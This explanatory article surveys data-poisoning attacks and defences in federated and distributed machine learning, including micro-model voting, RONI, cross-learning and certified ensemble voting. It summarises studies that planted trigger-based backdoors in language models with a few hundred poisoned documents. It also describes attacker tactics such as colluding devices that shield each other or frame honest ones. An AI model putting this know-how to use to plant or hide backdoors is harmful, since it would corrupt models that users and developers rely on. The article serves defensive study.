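# Detecting data poisoning across distributed devices through ensembles and peer verification

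## What is data poisoning, and why is it hard to see when data comes from many devices?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to make a model behave as an attacker wants. Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who supplies examples has some influence over the result. Poisoning can take very little skill. In 2016 Microsoft set its chatbot Tay to learn from the Twitter users who wrote to it, and they quickly taught it to produce racist abuse. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a less obvious attack on SpamBayes, an email filter. The attacker sends spam stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts flagging legitimate mail as spam.

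Training data now often comes from many contributors, meaning any devices, organisations or people that supply data, labels or a locally trained model. Poisoning is hard to detect in this setting because fresh data usually has no known correct answers to check it against, and in many systems only the contributor sees the data.

### Who can look at what

In the simplest arrangement, contributors send their samples to one organisation, which trains on the pooled data. The organisation can inspect any sample or label and may know who sent it, but nobody can read a whole web crawl, and carefully made poison can pass inspection. Goldblum and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters an image so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, while the network's internal representation of it moves close to that of another image the attacker wants misclassified.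 Contributors may also be anonymous. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) covers text planted in public web discussions. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), a small model's preference for the promoted name rose from 55.3% to 73.9%.

Federated learning keeps the data where it is. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training and too private to upload. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current model. Each device trains that model on its own data for a few passes and sends the result back. The server then takes a weighted average:

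$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that device $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total over the devices in the round. This method is called federated averaging. A device's update is the change it makes to the model in one round.

The server in this scheme receives updates but never samples or labels. McMahan and colleagues saw a privacy advantage in the fact that averaging does not require knowing who sent which update, so devices could send theirs through an anonymising network. They left devices that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their paper. Later systems added secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that masks each update so that the server can recover only their sum. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the server then cannot screen individual updates. This conflict between privacy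 and security is central because privacy is the main reason to use federated learning.

Peer-to-peer learning has no central server. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) surveys the variants, in which devices may pass models to their neighbours ("gossip" learning) or post them to a shared ledger. In gossip learning, each device receives only the models its neighbours send, and no one can see all of them. A hierarchical arrangement keeps the central server, but a local gateway first averages the updates from nearby devices, so the server receives only one combined update per region.

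### What attackers do

In label flipping, the crudest form of poisoning, the attacker leaves the inputs alone and changes their labels, for instance by marking every dog as a cat. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

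Attacks also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they target. Some target selected inputs, such as one person's voice or one class of image, while others are meant to lower accuracy overall. Broad attacks are easier to notice because someone will see that the model has got worse.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data, and the device then trains on it as the software prescribes. In model poisoning, the attacker skips the training or tampers with it, and sends an altered model or update. A contributor to federated learning can do either, because it controls its data, its labels and what it sends.

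### One round of averaging with flipped labels

A small example shows what the server sees. Suppose the model is a single number $w$, the estimated probability that a picture of a dog shows a dog. The model classifies the picture as "dog" when $w$ is above 0.5 and "cat" when $w$ is below 0.5. Five contributors each hold 100 dog pictures, and $w$ starts at 0.5. In each round, a contributor moves $w$ halfway towards the average of its own labels, counting "dog" as 1 and "cat" as 0.

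An honest contributor returns 0.75, an update of +0.25, while a contributor who has flipped every label returns 0.25, an update of −0.25. With four honest contributors and one flipper, the server's average is 0.65, so the model still recognises dogs but with less confidence than the correct 0.75. If two of the five are flippers, the average falls to 0.55. With three, it falls to 0.45 and the model labels dogs as cats. The server also weights contributors by data size, so a lone flipper with 400 pictures gets half the total weight and holds the average at 0.5.

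If the server can see individual updates, the one contributor who flipped labels stands out because their update has the opposite sign from the other four. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, +0.75. Five honest contributors who each mislabelled a fifth of their dogs by accident would produce the same sum.

Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning. One contributor who ignores the training procedure and returns −0.75 can lower the average to 0.45, which would take three label flippers who only alter their data. In this toy case the server could reject −0.75 immediately, because no set of labels can produce it. The updates of a real network, with thousands or billions of parameters, have no such obvious limit.

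### What label flipping did to real networks

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) ran this attack on small image classifiers. They split each dataset at random among 50 contributors, drew 5 per round and trained for 200 rounds. Between 2% and 50% of the contributors were malicious, and they could only relabel one class in their own data. The server was honest. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the table shows the results when malicious contributors relabelled dogs as cats. Recall is the share of dog photographs that the model classifies as dogs.

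| Malicious contributors | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog recall lost (percentage points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

With 40% of devices malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Someone watching only overall accuracy would have seen a slightly worse model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 10% of devices malicious, the combined change in recall across the eight classes not involved in the flip was at most 0.34 percentage points.

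It was also hard to predict from the clean model's mistakes which label flips would do the most damage. In four of the six comparisons that Tolpegin and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, relabelling aeroplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats, even though the clean model already mistook 200 test dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds.

The attack's effect depended heavily on its timing. When the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended up performing as well as a clean one. When they joined after round 75, the result depended heavily on who took part in the last few rounds. Final dog recall was 57.5% if at least one malicious contributor took part in the last round and 73.1% if none did. An attacker can improve its chance of being included in those rounds by keeping its devices plugged in and online while honest users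 are carrying their phones around.

Tolpegin and colleagues also proposed a defence. The server takes the part of each update that relates to the suspect class, reduces it to the few dimensions along which updates vary most, and looks for a separate cluster. When 2% to 20% of contributors were malicious, their updates separated clearly from the honest ones. But the random split had given every honest contributor a similar mix of pictures, so their updates were similar too. Real devices hold different data, so honest updates can differ enough to look like attacks.

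### A few hundred documents

Those experiments measure the attacker's strength as a share of contributors, and researchers on language models long assumed that an attacker likewise needed some percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase.

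The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text is, which rises sharply when the text is gibberish. An increase of 50 indicates visibly degraded output, and the trigger increased perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, where a developer adapts a trained model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

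The study did not test whether such backdoors survive the realistic safety training that models go through before release, or whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Anthropic adds in its summary that it is unclear how far the trend holds for larger models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of models' pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this training and was stronger in larger models. The most effective version worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion, though a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. In a single run with a different type of trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate was 1.4%. That is ten times the 2025 count, so 250 poisoned documents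 are not always enough.

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the same reading for fine-tuning, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. This threshold was higher than in the 2025 results. It is less clear how model size affects whether poisoning survives later training. In the experiments on planted web discussions, instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models than in smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. However, the two studies planted very different things (a general preference and a triggered command), and neither tested models larger than 4 billion parameters.

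The share of poisoned data matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text follows an approximate power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and the constants depend on the model and how long it has trained. Adding clean data reduces this kind of damage but does much less against a backdoor. A single contributor could plant a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents.

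### Judging contributors against each other

A defender who had a trusted answer for every sample could find poison by checking the data against those answers. Without them, the defender can only compare contributors with one another. Methods for doing this may compare labels, predictions, updates or whole models, but they all treat agreement as a sign of honesty and disagreement as grounds for suspicion.

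Majority voting works only if enough contributors are honest and their errors are independent. Suppose five people label the same picture and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five copy from the same source, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one person. If three work together to mislabel the picture, they can make the majority wrong whenever they choose, and the two honest labellers will appear to be the ones at fault.

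The honest-majority assumption is harder to satisfy than it first appears, for two reasons. First, a count of contributors offers little assurance if an attacker can easily gain control of more of them. Tolpegin and colleagues list three ways to do so, which are adding devices, compromising other people's devices, and bribing their owners. Second, the majority must hold wherever contributions are compared, which may be within a small group. If a server draws 5 contributors at random from 50, of whom 5 are malicious, honest contributors outnumber attackers nine to one overall, but attackers will still hold a majority in about one round in 200. That is roughly once in a training run of the length Tolpegin and colleagues used. With 10 malicious contributors, it happens about ten times in a run of the same length.

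Defenders can compare contributions for three purposes. They can try to find and delete the poisoned samples, which requires access to the samples. They can try to find the malicious contributors and exclude them or reduce their weight, which requires knowing who sent what. They can also combine the contributions in a way that limits the harm, which doesn't require identifying either. In the toy example, a server that took the median of the five returned values would get 0.75 with one flipper present, the same as with none, without having to detect the flipper. With three flippers, the median would be 0.25, which is worse than the plain average of 0.45.

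A method that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another. A malicious contributor may send mostly clean data, and an honest one may unknowingly have collected poisoned samples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a result from the same year in which poison making up less than 10% of the training data, spread across benign contributors, pushed a backdoor's success rate above 85%. Federated defences missed it because they were built to catch malicious contributors, and there were none.

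### How researchers score a defence

The true positive rate of a detector is the share of malicious contributors, or poisoned samples, that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest contributors, or clean samples, that it flags. Precision is the share of everything flagged that is malicious or poisoned. If 50 of 1,000 contributors are malicious, and a detector flags 45 of them along with 38 of the 950 honest ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 4%. But its precision is only 45 out of 83, or 54%, so nearly half of the contributors it flags are honest. At the same two rates, precision falls further as attackers become rarer.

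The rates at which a detector flags poisoned and clean samples are hard to interpret without knowing the attack. *RPP* (2026) reports both rates for many detectors. One of them, activation clustering, groups samples by the network's internal response to them. Against BadNets, an early backdoor attack that stamps a visible patch on images, it flags 97.8% of poisoned samples and 2.8% of clean ones. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it flags 9.3% of poisoned samples and 26.7% of clean ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

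Two further measures apply to the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and shows how much the defence harms performance for honest users. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. These are the only scores available for defences that tolerate poison without finding it, since they don't flag any participants. Definitions vary between papers. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and defined clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free outputs that stay in English. This measures how reliably the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger more than it measures the model's quality.

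### Simulating devices that differ

Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when each contributor holds, in effect, a random sample of the whole. It is non-IID when the distribution differs between honest contributors, as it does on real phones, where one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. Researchers rarely have data from real devices, so they divide a standard dataset unevenly among contributors.

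Researchers usually simulate uneven data across devices with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to divide CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated devices with 500 images each. They drew each device's mix of the ten classes from the distribution, using a concentration parameter $\alpha$ to control the unevenness. All devices have the same mix when $\alpha$ is very large, and each holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ shrank, and in the most skewed settings plain federated averaging reached only 30.1%, with no attacker present. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' direction into the server's update, raised that to 76.9%.

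Papers define $\alpha$ differently, so two defences tested at $\alpha = 0.5$ may have been tested at very different levels of heterogeneity. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so with ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$ each class gets a parameter of 0.05. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, gives every class the full 0.5. With ten equally common classes, two random samples from the same device have a 10% chance of belonging to the same class if all devices have the same mix. At $\alpha = 0.5$, that chance is 25% under the 2026 paper's definition and 70% under that of Hsu and colleagues.

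## How can models trained on separate parts of the data point to the poisoned part?

An organisation that can read its training data can divide it into parts, train a small model on each, and look for items that most of the models classify as abnormal. Poisoned items stand out this way if they are in only a few parts, because most of the models were trained without them. The defender doesn't need to know any correct answers in advance, but does need a way of dividing the data that leaves most parts clean.

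Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, developed this method for anomaly sensors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. They can catch attacks that nobody has catalogued. But they have to learn from real traffic, which already contains attacks, and a sensor that learns an attack as normal will miss later copies of it. Nobody can find these attacks by hand among millions of packets (the small units in which networks carry data).

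### Slicing and voting

The defender cuts the traffic record into slices of a few hours and trains one sensor, called a micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then tests every packet in the data to be cleaned. Let $L_{j,i}$ be 1 if micro-model $i$ finds packet $P_j$ abnormal and 0 if it finds the packet normal. The packet's score is the weighted share of micro-models that find it abnormal:

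$$\text{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_{j,i}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets each micro-model learned from. The defender removes every packet that scores above a threshold $V$ and trains the final sensor on the rest. The defender then uses the removed packets to build a separate model of abnormal traffic.

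This works because most attacks are brief. A worm outbreak, for instance, ends once administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines, so it appears in a few slices, while ordinary traffic appears in nearly all of them.

Suppose there are 25 slices with equal weights, and each micro-model accepts anything that resembles an item in its own slice.

| Item | Slices that contain it | Models that flag it | Score |
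|---|---|---|---|
| Brief attack | 2 | 23 | 0.92 |
| Rare honest item | 15 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Persistent attack | 20 | 5 | 0.20 |

With $V = 0.45$, the defender removes the brief attack and keeps the honest item, but misses the persistent attack. Lowering $V$ to 0.15 removes the persistent attack but also the honest item. No threshold removes the persistent attack and keeps the honest item, because the attack is more common than the honest item and the score measures only how common something is.

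Poison that appears in a share $p$ of the slices gets a score of $1-p$, so it survives when $p$ is at least $1-V$. At $V = 0.45$, the attacker has to poison at least 14 of the 25 slices. How widely the poison is spread matters more than how much there is, and the spread depends partly on how the defender divides the data. Slicing by time confines a brief attack to a few slices, as does slicing by contributor when the attacker controls only a few contributors. If the defender shuffled the data first, either kind of poison could end up in every slice.

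### Results on real network traffic

Cretu and colleagues used 500 hours of traffic from three servers, about four million packets. They built 100 micro-models from the first 300 hours, one for each three-hour slice. They then cleaned the next 100 hours, trained the final sensor on the result, and tested it on the last 100 hours. Each server's test traffic contained 70 to 99 attack packets, from attacks on web-forum software. They tried two existing sensors, Anagram and Payl, which both examine short byte sequences but learn from them differently. Each cell gives the share of attack packets detected, followed by the share of normal packets that raised a false alarm.

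| Sensor and training data | Server www1 | Server www | Server lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, uncleaned | 0% / 0.07% | 0% / 0.01% | 0% / 0.04% |
| Anagram, cleaned | 100% / 0.10% | 100% / 0.34% | 100% / 0.10% |
| Payl, uncleaned | 0% / 0.84% | 40% / 6.02% | 64.19% / 64.14% |
| Payl, cleaned | 76.76% / 6.64% | 61% / 10.43% | 86.54% / 2.40% |

Anagram detected none of the attacks before its training data was cleaned and all of them afterward. Payl improved less because it tends to miss attacks whose mix of bytes resembles the server's ordinary traffic, and better training data doesn't fix that. Its false alarms on the third server fell sharply as a side effect of the vote, which had removed packets of one particular length as abnormal. The uncleaned model had learned a misleading profile for those packets.

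The www1 test traffic contained about 775,000 packets, so at a false alarm rate of 0.10% the cleaned Anagram would have raised roughly 775 false alarms alongside 99 real ones, a precision of about 11%. On www the precision was about 3%. Cretu and colleagues propose sending suspicious packets to a "shadow" server, a slow, heavily monitored copy of the real one that can check whether a packet does harm. People then don't have to read the alarms, and honest users whose packets trigger a false alarm notice only a delay.

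These figures measure the retrained sensor's performance on new traffic. They show that cleaning helped, but not how many poisoned packets the vote removed from the training data, or how many honest ones it removed by mistake. Losing honest packets may not matter much for a traffic sensor. Cretu and colleagues want to discard rare honest material, such as the random strings in web cookies, because it carries little information about normal traffic. But an image classifier would perform worse if it lost its few photographs of an unusual breed of dog.

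The results also depend on a threshold, which Cretu and colleagues set between 0.15 and 0.45 because that gave the best detection. A defender who doesn't know where the attacks are can't set it this way. Cretu's doctoral thesis, *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (published under the name Ciocarlie, 2010), sets the slice length and threshold automatically from unlabelled traffic. On two traffic sources, this performed about as well as the best settings found by hand.

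Normal traffic also changes, for instance when an obscure web page becomes popular. At first the change appears only in the latest slice, so it looks like an attack. In *Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues propose retiring old micro-models as new ones arrive, but acknowledge that the sensor may still lag behind the change.

### When the poison is in every slice

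To test a persistent attack, Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into the data for every micro-model and into the data to be cleaned. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38% on the three servers. False alarms did not rise, so the operator could not have noticed the attack from the alarm rate.

A second experiment shows that an attack can be present in every slice and still be caught. Cretu and colleagues generated 2,100 samples with a program that rewrites malicious code so that each copy looks different. They put 20 samples into each of the 100 slices and the other 100 into the data to be cleaned. Every micro-model flagged all 100 of these because, on average, 82% of their byte sequences were unfamiliar, even though every micro-model had trained on other copies of the attack. To get through, an attacker must make most of the micro-models learn to accept the poison.

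The amount of poison needed to compromise a model depends on the model. A single packet per slice was enough to compromise Anagram, while Souly and colleagues needed between 100 and 250 documents to plant a backdoor in their language models. An attacker who spread 250 documents evenly over 25 slices would put only ten in each. That is probably too few for a model trained on one slice to learn the backdoor, even though a model trained on all the data would learn it. If so, slicing could expose some poison spread thinly across the whole dataset. But the attacker could add more documents, and the defender would have to pay to train 25 language models.

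The micro-models can also stay in service and vote on each new prediction, which limits the harm without identifying any poison.

### Comparing notes between sites

If an attack has saturated the data at one site, other sites may have been exposed to it more briefly and removed it. Cretu and colleagues therefore had sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, which each site built from the packets its vote had removed. Models of normal traffic would be less useful to share because normal traffic differs between sites.

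They tried two ways of using a neighbour's abnormal model. In the direct method, a site deletes from its own model every byte sequence that also appears in a neighbour's abnormal model. In the indirect method, the site removes any of its training packets that a neighbour's abnormal model recognises, then trains its model again.

To test both methods, they treated the three servers as separate sites and poisoned one at a time, using each of the four attacks found in their traffic. Both methods raised average detection at the poisoned site from between 45% and 52% to 100%. The direct method took under half a minute, but false alarms roughly doubled or rose even more, because it also deleted sequences that were normal at the poisoned site but unusual at its neighbours. The indirect method took between 11 and 33 minutes, and false alarms stayed between 0.10% and 0.26%.

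In every test, the other two sites were clean and honest. The exchange depends on this more than the voting within a site does, because a site removes a packet if it matches even one neighbour's abnormal model. A dishonest neighbour could make other sites delete good data by putting legitimate traffic into its abnormal model. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge this attack and leave the defence to later work.

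### Removing data and measuring the effect

Voting finds data that looks unusual, but defenders can also test whether data does damage by comparing models trained with and without it. The best-known version of this test is Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI, which began as a defence for SpamBayes, the email filter described earlier. The defender sets aside some trusted messages, trains the filter with and without one new message, and compares the results on the trusted set. If adding the new message makes the filter clearly worse, the defender leaves the message out.

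Testing one item at a time is slow, and a single item rarely changes a model much. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, test groups of items instead. They work with readings from the "internet of things" (IoT), networks of sensors and other connected devices. They group the readings by recorded origin, such as the sensor, the factory or the version of the device's software, assuming that a source of poison tends to supply many poisoned readings. Testing a group together adds up the small effects of its members. For 1,200 readings from 12 sensors, RONI would run 1,200 tests, while grouping by sensor would take 12.

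The running example is a regulator that uses sensors around factories to learn which emissions worsen air quality. Hardware in each sensor signs its readings so that nobody can fake where they came from. But a factory manager could still release a harmful chemical next to a sensor on a day when the air was otherwise clean, and the sensor would accurately record readings suggesting that the chemical was harmless.

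The defender links each reading to its origin, divides the data into groups, and trains the model with and without each group. If leaving a group out improves accuracy on trusted data by more than a threshold, the defender discards that group. Removing honest data also changes accuracy slightly, so Baracaldo and colleagues set the threshold by running the same test on groups known to be honest. In their experiments, they ran 20 trials and set it one standard deviation above the average change. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one honest group in six would exceed this threshold, so a defender who wanted to avoid discarding data from honest devices would need a higher one.

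When there are many groups, removing one hardly affects the model, so Baracaldo and colleagues suggest testing a group against 10 to 20 others chosen at random, and repeating the test several times with different choices. The grouping also has to match how the attacker works. Grouping by factory makes sense if one manager controls all the sensors at a site, but it would spread the poisoned data thinly across the groups if an attacker controlled a single sensor at each of many sites.

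### How much trusted data the test needs

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate classes with a boundary. Their first experiment used artificial data with two classes, with 1,000 points from ten honest devices and 200 from two malicious ones. The defence needed at least 100 trusted points to do better than no defence. With 380, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on the honest data.

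In a further test, the defender had 300 trusted points, and the number of malicious devices rose from one to seven out of ten. The method improved the final model even when seven devices were malicious. Majority voting would have failed with that many, but the comparison on trusted data doesn't depend on how many contributors are honest.

In another experiment, a classifier learned to tell handwritten 4s from 0s using 120 training points, including 20 poisoned ones designed to move the boundary as far as possible. The grouped method already helped a great deal with 90 trusted points, whereas a calibrated version of RONI needed at least 120 trusted points to help at all.

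These trusted sets are large for such small problems. In the handwriting experiment, the defender had about as much trusted data as untrusted data and could have considered training on the trusted data alone. Baracaldo and colleagues compare models trained on honest data, on all the data, and on data filtered by each defence, but they don't include a model trained only on the trusted set. The method would be more useful where a few hundred trusted items were enough to check a far larger collection, but these experiments did not test that case.

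The trusted data must also include inputs that the attack affects. Removing a backdoored group does not visibly change accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attack on one person's voice also goes unnoticed if the trusted set has no recordings of that person.

Trusted data from many places can reveal attacks that wouldn't show up on a single trusted dataset. *CELEST* (2022) describes a federated system for detecting network threats in which several contributors each keep a small trusted dataset. If one contributor's update raises the model's error on these datasets by more than a threshold, the system removes that contributor and undoes its update. This check can catch a backdoor only if one of the datasets happens to contain the trigger.

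### Testing without trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues also adapted their method to cases where no data is trusted. They randomly split each device's data into a training part and an evaluation part. To test a device, they train one model on the training data from all devices and another on the training data from all devices except that one. They then compare the two models on the other devices' evaluation data, so that the tested device's own evaluation data can't skew the result. If the model trained without the device's data does better, they discard that device's data.

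The other devices now serve as the reference, and some of them may be malicious too. On the handwriting task, the method improved the final model when 8% or 17% of the devices were malicious. At 25%, the results section reports no improvement over having no defence, although the paper says elsewhere that the method still helps at that level. The reported failure point is well below a majority of devices, and far below the 70% that the method tolerated with trusted data.

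Malicious devices can protect each other. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated this with a classifier that sorts points on a line into class 0 or class 1, with the true boundary at 0. They generated 200 honest points. Device A then added 40 points at 5 and device B added 40 at 2.5, all falsely labelled as class 0. Together these points pushed the learned boundary to 4.54.

To test A, the defender removes its data. The boundary moves back towards its true position and passes B's points at 2.5, which the model now correctly assigns to class 1. Because B's labels for those points are false, the correct predictions count as mistakes, and measured accuracy drops from 89% to 78%. A's poisoned data therefore appears to improve the model, so the defender keeps it.

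B can also use this trick to frame an honest device. B places its false points just beyond the shifted boundary, so that removing the honest device moves the boundary past them. Accuracy then seems to rise, and the defender discards the honest data.

In both cases B's own points still look like poison, and in the simulation the test did catch B. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore suggest re-testing the other devices whenever one is found to be malicious, since B can no longer hide A's poison once B is removed. Re-testing raises the number of tests from roughly the number of devices to as many as its square, so 100 devices could need 10,000 tests instead of about 100. It also requires at least one of the colluding devices to fail its test first.

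### Giving the same data to more than one machine

The methods so far compare models trained on different data, so unusual but clean data can look poisoned. A central server that distributes the data can avoid this by giving the same part to two machines, which should then produce nearly the same model. *Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning* (2020) presents a similar scheme, called cross-learning, for a server that divides a large training job among many machines. It proves that cross-learning creates "training loops" and derives the best number of them.

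Sharing data among machines in a loop can help find the poisoned part. Suppose machines A and B both train on part 1 of the data, B and C on part 2, C and D on part 3, and D and A on part 4. Each machine trains a separate model on each of its two parts. The server then compares the learned parameters of the two models trained on each part and treats a difference above a threshold as a sign of poisoning.

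If someone corrupts the data on C, the results for parts 2 and 3 disagree while those for parts 1 and 4 match. C is the only machine involved in both disagreements, so the server can identify it as the source. With just two machines sharing the same part, the server could detect a problem but not tell which machine caused it.

Collusion defeats this arrangement as well. If C and D corrupt their shared part in the same way, their results for part 3 match, and the disagreements on parts 2 and 4 separate A and B from C and D. The server then has two pairs whose members agree with each other, and it has no way to determine which pair is honest.

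In a second version of the scheme, the server also does some of the training. In the example, it could settle the dispute by training on part 2 itself and checking whether its result matched B's or C's. The paper includes a method for allocating the server's limited computing time. In simulations, the basic scheme improved the final model's accuracy by up to 20% for support vector machines and up to 60% for logistic regression, a simple method for estimating the probability of a class. Both models are far simpler than a modern neural network. The second version cut wasted computing resources by 20% to 100%.

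Giving two machines the same data catches corruption that happens after the server sends the data out. If a contributor poisoned the data before the server received it, both machines would train on the same poisoned data and their results would match. The server also needs to hold the raw data to copy it, so the scheme doesn't suit federated learning.

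## When does a vote guarantee the right answer without finding the poison?

When models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each new input, poison that reaches only a few models can change only a few votes, so a wide enough majority survives. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) turned this into a certificate, a proof that a given prediction cannot change unless the attacker poisons more than a stated amount of data.

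### Counting the votes an attacker needs

The defender assigns each training sample to one of $k$ parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder. The defender then trains one base model on each part. All $k$ models vote on the class of a new input, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.

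Each sample goes to exactly one part, so adding or removing a sample affects one base model and changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The number of changes that a prediction for input $x$ can withstand is therefore about half the gap:

$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

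Here $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class $c'$. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed numbering, so the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ equals 1 if $c'$ comes before $c$ and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 base models vote on a photograph. "Dog" gets 31 votes, "cat" gets 12, and the other seven go to other classes. The gap is 19, so the prediction withstands nine corrupted models. If the attacker turns nine "dog" votes into "cat" votes, "dog" still wins 22 to 21. If the attacker turns a tenth, "cat" wins 22 to 21.

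Nine corrupted models correspond to nine added or removed samples. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it in effect removes the original from one part and adds a new version, possibly to a different part. The same 19-vote gap therefore covers only four altered samples.

The proof requires that an untouched part always produces the same model. Training a neural network normally involves random choices, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds and sort the samples before training. The defender can calculate the certificate from the data as received, without a clean copy, because the limit on how many votes can change is the same whether one starts from the original data or the poisoned data. If the gap is 19 votes on the data as received, and the attacker added or removed at most nine samples, then an ensemble trained on the original data would have given the same answer.

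### The price in accuracy

A vote among $k$ models can withstand at most $k/2$ changes, so a strong certificate needs many models, but each model then learns from less data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

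| Dataset | Base models | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that an ensemble of models trained on about 20 images each still reaches 93% accuracy by voting. On CIFAR-10, the largest ensemble gets fewer than half of the test images right even without an attack. The best median certificate covers nine of the 50,000 training images, far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in a language model.

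These figures are pessimistic in two ways. The proof assumes that one poisoned sample gives the attacker full control of a base model's vote, which is rarely true in practice. It also lets the attacker choose a different set of poisoned samples for every test image, while a real attacker must use one poisoned dataset for all of them. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured the second effect for a single change to the CIFAR-10 data. With 50 base models, 67.85% of test images had individual certificates, while no single change could lower accuracy across the test set below 68.79%. The difference is under one percentage point, but they did not measure it for larger attacks.

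Certificates become much stronger when the attacker can change only labels. In Levine and Feizi's version for this case, every base model learns general visual features from all the images without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 base models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate, and it was certified to stay correct on half of the test images despite 392 flipped labels. The defender must trust the images, as when an organisation uses its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them.

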